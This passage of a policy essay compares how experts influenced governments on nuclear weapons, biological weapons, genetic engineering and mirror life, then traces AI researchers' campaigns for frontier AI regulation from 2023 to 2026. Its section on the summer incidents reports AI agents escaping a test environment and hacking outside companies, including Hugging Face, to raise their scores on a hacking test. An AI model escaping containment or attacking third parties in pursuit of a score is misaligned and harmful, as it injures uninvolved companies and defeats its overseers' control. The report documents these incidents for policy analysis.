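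NIH is also replacing the rules that developed from its 1976 guidelines. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) would cover all biomedical laboratory work with natural germs as well as genetically modified ones, at any institution that receives NIH money. Each institution's safety committee would need at least two outside members to represent the surrounding community, and would have to publish its minutes. Companies with no NIH funding could again choose whether to comply.

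### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed form of amino acids and their DNA from the right-handed form of a sugar. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and DNA, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules and could reproduce.

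Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and most experts think it would take at least another decade. The main fear is that immune systems would fail to recognise it, because they identify germs largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either, and most antibiotics probably would not work. It could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria can, but if those were enough, it might infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

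In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously hoped to create such bacteria, according to JCVI, a genomics institute. They recommended that research aimed at creating these organisms "not be permitted" and that funders refuse to pay for it (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They would reconsider only if strong evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

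They applied this even to mirror bacteria engineered to be unable to survive outside a laboratory, and so rejected the main safeguard of 1975. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain that the Asilomar approach does not suit mirror life because rules that adjust to new evidence work only if there are early warning signs and time to respond. With mirror life, containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

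The scientists had the most immediate effect on their own field. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, said that virtually everyone who had wanted to build mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund such work. Nearly 100 people signed a similar appeal at a meeting in February 2025, fifty years after Asilomar.

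Governments and public funders were slower to act. Britain's chief scientific adviser held a roundtable, and the government published the notes as *Mirror life* (2025), with a reminder that they were not policy. The main British research funder did no more than add mirror life to its guidance on research that could be misused. In *Danger in the mirror*, a biosecurity expert told The Biologist he was disappointed that major funders had not imposed an immediate moratorium. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium but cannot impose one.

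The United States went further in July 2026, when it listed the creation of mirror organisms in a footnote to its ban on funding gain-of-function research. The footnote is good evidence that the scientists influenced policy. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) points out that nobody had assessed the risk thoroughly before the 2024 warning, and a policy prompted by Covid-19 would probably not have covered mirror organisms without it. But the scientists were lucky that officials were already writing a suitable policy, and the ban applies only to federal money. No binding international ban exists. Kalra and colleagues recommend working with China to develop one, since a ban limited to American allies could start a race.

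Some biologists think the alarm about mirror bacteria is excessive. The essay *Mirror Life* cites Alexander Titus, a writer on biotechnology policy, who argues that people have repeatedly predicted disasters from new biology, starting with recombinant DNA, and that only the benefits arrived. His argument has some force, because many of the claims about mirror bacteria are extrapolations that nobody can fully test without making the bacteria. But the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about an organism so unlike those earlier inventions, and some of the precautions may have helped prevent disasters. According to WHO, society would also lose little by forgoing mirror bacteria, because chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without them.

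Agreeing on which earlier steps to forbid will be harder. Some scientists want to stop at the mirror ribosome, which a mirror cell would use to make its proteins. Others worry about losing useful research along the way. The organisers of a September 2026 conference in Singapore proposed a compromise in the Straits Times article *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They would leave work on individual mirror molecules alone and increase scrutiny as researchers combine the parts needed for a cell that can copy itself.

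## What separated influence from failure

Biologists got most of the rules they wanted for genetic engineering in two years. The physicists who tried to keep individual countries from having nuclear weapons failed, although they were more famous and had better access to leaders. The table compares the eight cases, with two rows each for the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons because the experts in each case asked for opposite things.

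| Request | Main route | Heard / taken up | Shaped the decision | Effect on the danger | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an atomic bomb, 1939–1942 | Official British report | Yes / yes | Yes | Increased it | Some government would soon have built one anyway |
| Put atomic energy under international control, 1944–1946 | Private appeals, then an official committee | Yes / yes, after Hiroshima | Partly, until Baruch revised the plan | None | Stalin would have refused any plan |
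| Renounce the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Official committee | Yes / yes | No | None | Truman and Congress already leaned towards building it |
| Build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 | Lobbying of officials and Congress | Yes / yes | Probably hastened it | Increased it | The Soviet atomic test made the decision almost inevitable |
| Protect the bombers, later also build more missiles, 1951–1957 | RAND briefings and an official panel | Yes / yes | Yes on bombers, less clearly on missiles | Safer bombers, but a bigger arms race | The Soviet buildup was already changing American plans |
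| End nuclear testing, 1954–1963 | Public campaigning and official advice | Yes / yes | Partly | Less fallout, but testing moved underground | The superpowers wanted to settle their differences over Germany |
| Limit missile defences, 1958–1972 | Network with members in office, Senate testimony | Yes / yes | Partly | Few defences, but many more warheads | Vietnam left Nixon unable to outbuild the Soviet Union |
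| Give up American biological weapons, 1963–1970 | White House contacts and publicity | Yes / yes | Somewhat, and strongly on toxins | Ended the American programme but not the Soviet one | The armed forces saw little use for them |
| Expand Soviet biological weapons, about 1970–1971 | Memorandum to party leaders | Yes / yes | Probably | Increased it | Generals already wanted to save the programme |
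| Make genetic engineering safer, 1974–1976 | Self-restraint, then research funders | Yes / yes | Yes | Unclear, as the danger may have been small | The rules cost the government almost nothing |

In every case in the table, governments eventually heard the experts and took up the issue, so the cases differ only in what the governments decided and how the danger changed. Three of the requests that governments granted, at least in part, were for new weapons, which made the world more dangerous.

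### Influence without the power to decide

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from the history of the atomic scientists that to affect decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". In *Linkpost*, a review of their study, Langosco (2022) accepts the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with, but is not fully convinced by Burja and Lerangis's stronger conclusion.

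In Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), Lerangis explains Szilard's failure by comparing him with Vannevar Bush. Since the 1920s Szilard had wanted to create a "Bund", an order of gifted people who would guide society, and he expected scientists to have authority over the technology they understood best. James Byrnes, whom he lobbied in 1945, recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression. Bush knew Washington better. In 1940 he won over Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins first, and the president then approved his proposed weapons research agency in less than ten minutes. Bush later agreed with critics who called this an "end run" around established channels. Once in charge, he did not let others bypass him in the same way, and when Ernest Lawrence pressed him about fission in 1941, Bush told him to use the agency's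 internal procedures or remain "utterly on the outside".

This is good evidence for the weaker claim, but Bush does not fit the stronger one well. He could not order a full-scale bomb programme himself and had to persuade Roosevelt. Albert Wohlstetter did not command the bombers, and Matthew Meselson held no office when he influenced Nixon's decision on toxins. Readers of the study objected that one case cannot support such a general rule, and pointed to the arms control agreements of the early 1970s.

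None of these people had influence reliably, as Burja and Lerangis could point out, but neither did people in power. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the Soviet biological weapons programme but left its managers in place. Vannevar Bush still had his office and his access in 1944, when his advice on international control had no effect. In 1941 he had offered Roosevelt a weapon in wartime, and in 1944 he wanted to share information with a rival, so what he asked for probably mattered more than his position.

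### Patient networks

*The emergence of cooperation*, Adler's study of arms control, supports a more hopeful view. *Linkpost*, a forum post about the study, concludes that communities of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions by acting strategically. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the best example among the eight cases, because the theorists had spent years developing the idea behind it and some had taken government jobs.

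Ideas can also take much longer to reach a government. Von Hippel notes that Eduard Shevardnadze, Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign minister, traced their "new thinking" on security to the thirty-year-old manifesto that had led to the Pugwash Conferences. Shevardnadze may have claimed this origin for its prestige, but the conferences had kept Soviet scientists in touch with such ideas, which makes the link plausible.

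*Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis on American-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, found that a network of scientists and strategists from the two countries helped their governments work out where to cooperate after the Soviet Union broke up. Their work included joint projects between laboratories. Contacts made during the Cold War were among the main reasons for the early successes. The network lost influence as Russian scientists lost resources and bureaucratic interests deepened its existing divisions.

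The hydrogen bomb is the hardest case for this view. The General Advisory Committee advised from inside the government, and none of the members present favoured a crash programme, yet it was overruled within three months. Haas concedes that while expert networks influence the form of a policy, the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the experts' wishes. This fits the missile defence treaty, where the theorists affected what Nixon's agreement limited but not why he wanted one.

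### Advice that suits those in power

Much of the record supports the sceptics' view that experts win when their advice suits the people in charge. Melvin Laird backed a strict limit on missile defences once he expected Congress to refuse the money for more. Nixon gave up weapons his generals hardly wanted. No leader in the eight cases clearly gave up something he valued because an expert asked him to.

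Almost any decision can be made to fit the sceptics' view afterwards, so a fair test needs evidence of what officials wanted before they got the advice. In two cases, that evidence counts against the sceptics. According to Palladium, Bush doubted the case for fission research so much that he commissioned a report and then a second report on the first. He also disregarded an unofficial copy of the British findings and went to Roosevelt only when the official version arrived. Air Force officers at first rejected RAND's advice on bomber bases, which the Air Force later adopted.

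In both cases the experts persuaded officials to change their methods but not their aims. Bush wanted to win the war, and the Air Force wanted bombers that could fight a war. The opponents of the hydrogen bomb had a harder task because they were asking Truman to accept that the Soviet Union might have a weapon the United States lacked. The sceptics are mostly right that experts don't change officials' aims, but they underestimate how much experts can change by showing officials a better way to achieve those aims.

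### Starting and stopping programmes

The five wartime atomic programmes show that starting a weapons programme on a small scale was fairly easy. But according to Ord, Japan's had about 100 researchers and the Soviet one about 20 scientists in 1943, and only the United States paid for the enormous factories a bomb required. These differences in scale qualify the common claim that experts start weapons programmes more easily than they stop them.

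Stopping a programme usually takes more people's agreement than starting one. Yuri Ovchinnikov had to convince one party leadership to pay for biological weapons, whereas Niels Bohr's plan needed Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin to agree. Experts still helped to stop atmospheric testing, the American biological weapons programme and the Army's plan to dump nerve gas at sea, but in each case the government could stop without losing much. So the claim holds for weapons that governments consider essential but is weak for others.

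Decisions to build have also tended to last longer than decisions to hold back. The missile defence treaty and the limits on strategic weapons have ended, while the United States and Russia still have hydrogen bombs. The American renunciation of biological weapons, however, has lasted more than half a century, perhaps because the United States has had little reason to reverse it.

### Conditions that recur in the successes

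The clearest comparison comes from November 1969, when Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nerve gas. He had the same advisers for both decisions, but nerve gas had much stronger support in the armed forces, which suggests that weak institutional opposition mattered a great deal.

The 1963 test ban is a similar but less clear comparison. The treaty allowed underground tests, perhaps because they were hard to detect or because of a wish to keep the weapons laboratories working. Detection had improved greatly by the 1990s, but the US Senate still refused to ratify a complete ban, so opposition to a ban was probably at least as important as the difficulty of verifying one.

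Verification helps reduce the danger more than it helps get an agreement signed. The Biological Weapons Convention was easier to sign because it had no inspections, but their absence also made it easier to violate.

In nearly every success, an official wanted what the experts were offering or came to want it, as Bush, Laird and the managers at the National Institutes of Health did. An official's support was not enough when a foreign government also had to agree. Byrnes and Dean Acheson wanted a plan for international control and got a good one, but Stalin did not want it.

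Specific proposals seem to help mainly when officials are already looking for something to do and can act without a rival's consent. The British bomb report and the Asilomar rules were both specific, and both influenced policy, but the Acheson–Lilienthal plan was more detailed than either and was never carried out.

Good timing helped whoever had a proposal ready, including supporters of a test ban after the Cuban missile crisis and supporters of the hydrogen bomb after the first Soviet atomic test.

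Von Hippel would add public interest to these conditions, arguing that scientists have been able to change nuclear policy when the public cared about it, and that public interest has declined since the Cold War. The debate over fallout and the fight over civilian control support his argument. But officials made their decisions about bomber bases, toxins and the first atomic bomb largely in private, so public interest seems to matter most to outsiders who want to stop something. Public concern can also be mistaken, as it was when American voters worried about a missile gap that did not exist.

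### Conditions that recur in the failures

Secrecy was the most consistent obstacle to experts' influence. When Einstein suggested that he and Bohr inform leading scientists in other countries, Bohr thought they should obey wartime security rules, according to CERN Courier. After the war, the FBI and a congressional committee used selective leaks to smear members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists, whose lawyers often could not see the relevant information, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Secrecy was less of a problem for insiders, and Kissinger thought it had helped the 1969 decision on biological weapons.

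Disagreement among experts was less damaging. The younger atomic scientists won civilian control of atomic energy even though their most famous senior colleagues had backed the rival bill. But a split lets officials choose the advice they prefer. This hurt the hydrogen bomb's opponents because Truman was already inclined to build it.

Relying on one leader was a gamble. Bohr lost Roosevelt's support within weeks, whereas Meselson's reliance on Kissinger paid off.

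Experts fared worse when they relied on one technical claim, as the advocates of denaturing, the test ban negotiators of 1958 and the hydrogen bomb's opponents in 1950 all did. When their claim failed, even their arguments that did not depend on it became less persuasive.

### Who else had a say

Aidinoff and Kaiser, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, found that scientists never held "unilateral sway" over nuclear weapons, genetic engineering or the polygraph, known as the lie detector. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, improved the polygraph in 1921, and a court rejected its results the next year. Scientists later helped keep it out of criminal trials. But a 1983 government study estimated that American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to screen workers. Scientific criticism had much more effect in court,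 where a judge had to rule on the evidence, than on thousands of employers who could each decide for themselves.

Aidinoff and Kaiser's finding holds for all eight cases. The financier Bernard Baruch rewrote the plan for international control, suburban residents helped turn Congress against missile defences, and the city of Cambridge added its own rules for genetic engineering. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough, and that other people should help write the rules and review them regularly. The hearings in Cambridge are good evidence for this. But wider participation does not always improve a decision. Baruch's changes made an agreement with Moscow even less likely.

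### How much eight cases can prove

The eight cases provide about as much evidence as three or four independent ones, because Szilard, Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe each appear in several of them and most of the decisions were American. Earlier cases also affected later ones. There would have been no hydrogen bomb debate without the atomic bomb, and the treatment of Oppenheimer may have made later advisers more cautious.

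With so few successes, it is easy to find patterns that mean nothing. A condition that is present in half of all cases and has no effect on the outcome would still have a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all of five independent successes. If the successes are so closely linked that they amount to only three, the chance rises to one in eight. Someone who checked eight unrelated conditions of this kind would then have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that fitted every success.

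The bias towards famous cases makes the problem worse. Ord warns that his own list of people who influenced the atomic bomb probably favours those whose actions were easy to observe and those who turned out to matter.

Two cases, Bush and Wohlstetter, are enough to show that experts can change important decisions without having the power to make them.

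## AI researchers and governments, 2023–2026

Since 2023, AI researchers have tried to persuade governments to control frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Like the atomic scientists, many of them helped to build what they are warning about. But the atomic scientists mostly worked for governments, whereas many AI researchers work for companies that compete to sell the technology. The heads of those companies have become some of the best-known advisers on how to control it, and their motives are harder to judge.

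### The warnings of 2023 and the first institutes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signers, who included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought at the time that slowing down made little sense because models were not yet capable enough to act on their own.

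In May 2023, Bengio, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks, signed too. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign but gave officials nothing specific to adopt.

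The British government responded first. In June it put Ian Hogarth in charge of a taskforce on frontier AI. Hogarth, a technology investor, had called in April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". In November the government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and the United States set up a similar body. The new institutes did roughly what many researchers wanted, but they depended on companies for access and could not stop a release.

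The governments at Bletchley also asked Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members with a similar purpose. Neither the report nor the panel recommends specific policies, and it is hard to point to a government decision that depended on either.

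Governments then became less interested in safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how international meetings shifted their focus to investment and adoption while the US federal government opposed state AI rules. The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that June that the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

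### State laws

In 2024 California came close to enacting a much stronger law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic risks, take precautions and undergo outside audits, and it would have let the state sue them for harm. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and former Google executive, argued that developers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the law required of them. He told Myrow, in *California could be the first state to require standards*, that the bill would produce lawyers' fees without making AI safer. Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi called it well intentioned but ill informed.

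Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, although he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group recommended more transparency, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the shift from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. The opponents of SB 1047 therefore probably influenced SB 53 as much as the supporters did.

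New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, arguing in part that a patchwork of rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican leader, calling a Republican bill on frontier AI "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one.

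### The June order on access before release

The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), officials had dismissed concerns about AI's security risks. Anthropic itself had identified the danger and limited the model's release.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement.

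Researchers and their employers had supplied the basic idea. In 2023 OpenAI was already advocating licences for powerful models. By July 2024 the American institute had issued guidelines on preventing the misuse of models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*), so the order asked for something several companies were already doing.

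The AI model Mythos explains the timing of government action much better than any open letter does. Officials had known about the researchers' warnings for three years, but they acted within two months of seeing a model that could do the damage the researchers had warned about.

Worries about competition explain why the order is so weak. In late May the White House had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign a nearly identical draft, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) attributes the delay to fears that the order would make the United States less competitive. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review (Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*). Rivalry with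 China is hard to separate from industry pressure here, because companies that dislike regulation also invoke China. The industry was also divided. Amodei responded to the order by proposing mandatory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The government would probably have reacted to Mythos even if nobody had campaigned since 2023, but it might not have had a testing centre or a developed idea of what to do. The order's test covers hacking but leaves out much of what the researchers feared, including biological weapons and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

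### Export controls against Anthropic

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The department cited national security and did not publish its directive (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

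Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls, and a legal technology company sued. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

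Officials had therefore found a way to block a model without a new law, by using powers Congress created to control exports. Because the directive is secret, nobody outside the government can tell whose technical advice it followed, if any. The safeguards may have made the models safer, but companies could not learn from the episode what they would have to do next time.

### The summer incidents and the call to slow down

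On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but nobody had told the models to attack these companies.

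Researchers inside the companies had been preparing their own appeal. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The paper asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

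This statement has the clearest link to a bill. In August two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill to have CAISI track how much AI research the companies' own systems do, including work that no human reviews. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) says the bill "responds directly" to the statement. The researchers had asked for tools to slow AI development, but the bill would only measure it. The sponsors also cited the July break-out, so they might well have introduced a bill without the statement, though perhaps not one about AI systems doing AI research.

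In September the dispute became public. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, had recently left Anthropic, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". On 9 September his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Unlike Joseph Rotblat in 1944, Coxon could publicly explain why he left. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded employees to follow them.

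Bengio's advice has a drawback. *Pacing the Frontier* impressed members of Congress partly because its signers still worked at the companies, and people who leave can no longer see unreleased models. Resignation does seem to have been better publicity. Coxon's departure helped make anxiety about severe risks mainstream, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Benton planned to work on independent evaluations, which might preserve some access from outside the companies.

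Three days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He argued that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a stronger group might do. Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026) describes the three steps he proposed: each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate, and governments would seek a global arrangement, possibly with a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk broadly agreed.

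On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. Chinese officials saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American lead, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*.

### The September accord

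Two weeks after dismissing the warnings, Trump signed a one-page agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four commitments:

- controls to monitor models and stop them from hacking
- an internal team to check the controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board to oversee both

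Trump described this as "self-policing". Turning the commitments into law might make sense "over time", according to the text.

The idea of outside audits was at least two years old and had appeared in SB 1047 and in a draft federal bill released in June. On 12 September, Amodei had revived it in a stronger form, with evaluators working inside the companies. The accord kept the outside auditor but left out employee-like access for evaluators and any slowing of development.

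The White House wanted an agreement because of the summer's incidents, not because of the experts' argument about catastrophe, which Trump had just rejected. The experts had made the proposal familiar, but they did not set its terms, which reflect the companies' interests and the race with China. Trump regards the industry as vital to global competition and to the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Audits suited everyone involved because the companies could promise them without slowing down.

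The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after meeting with the companies. By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor, form a monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. It should have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the promises remain voluntary.

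### Proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI (compared in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico obtained in October (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

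| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government could block one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Independent organisations | If it is dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones stand |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Always, because release needs approval | Stronger ones stand |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it fails federal standards or looks unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones stand |
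| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Overrides some |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills that would let regulators limit how fast a company's models improve, so it comes closest to what the researchers asked for in July. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then the models could be very different.

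Some of the FRONTIER Act's wording came from the states. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the federal draft released in June lacked the words "single incident". The July text, published as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes those words and the same figures. The idea for the Act's independent testing organisations dates from 2019, when Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, proposed a market of government-licensed private regulators. The organisation Fathom has since promoted a similar scheme, and in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, its chief executive praised the Act for adopting it.

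Sponsors of AI bills usually mention incidents first. Representative Ted Lieu presented a bill requiring an emergency shutdown as a response to the Hugging Face attack and the trouble over Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, cited both "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The incidents seem to have created an opportunity for legislation, and experts already had proposals ready.

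Public opinion also helped. In a September poll reported by AP, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But none of the bills is law, and Trump could veto any of them.

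The last of the four tests is whether the danger changed, and the researchers have achieved little on it so far. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Meanwhile, AI systems are doing more of the work of building their successors, a trend that worried him in September.

### Experts who disagree

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who has called it preposterous to fear that AI will wipe out humanity. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict the models. The summer's attacks are evidence against the view that developers already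 had their models under control. They do not settle whether AI could cause human extinction, since the damage was limited and people discovered the attacks.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think warnings about catastrophe distract from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, complained in 2026 of "a narrow vision of AI regulation" centred on national security and frontier models, according to PureSource News. The June order, whose tests cover only hacking, fits her description.

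Some people want much stricter limits on AI than the company chiefs do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. When Amodei published more detailed legislative proposals on 30 November, safety experts objected that his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)).

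This disagreement mattered most in 2024, when Newsom had to decide whether to sign SB 1047 and eminent computer scientists were on both sides. By 2026 members of Congress could point to actual attacks, so the disagreement mattered less.

### Who stands to gain

Almost every expert in this debate has money or a career at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A slowdown could protect a leading company from its rivals, but it could also cost Anthropic a great deal, as Trump observed of the industry. Anthropic's commercial position therefore does not prove that its warnings are insincere.

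Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence of how commercial interests affect its advice. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop its successor. He may have changed his mind or responded to the criticism.

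Opponents of regulation have interests too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he dismissed the risk of extinction, and Ng invests in AI companies, which might have had to pay to comply with laws like SB 1047. Independent evaluators would get more work if Congress required audits. People who resign from AI companies have less to gain, though they may still own shares in their old employer.

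Competition also limits what well-meaning companies can do by themselves. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. If companies slow down together, they may break antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies therefore have a good reason to ask for government rules, whatever their other motives.

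### Military AI

Most of these proposals concern commercial models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that researchers should also address weapons and military decision-making. Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but write in a personal capacity.

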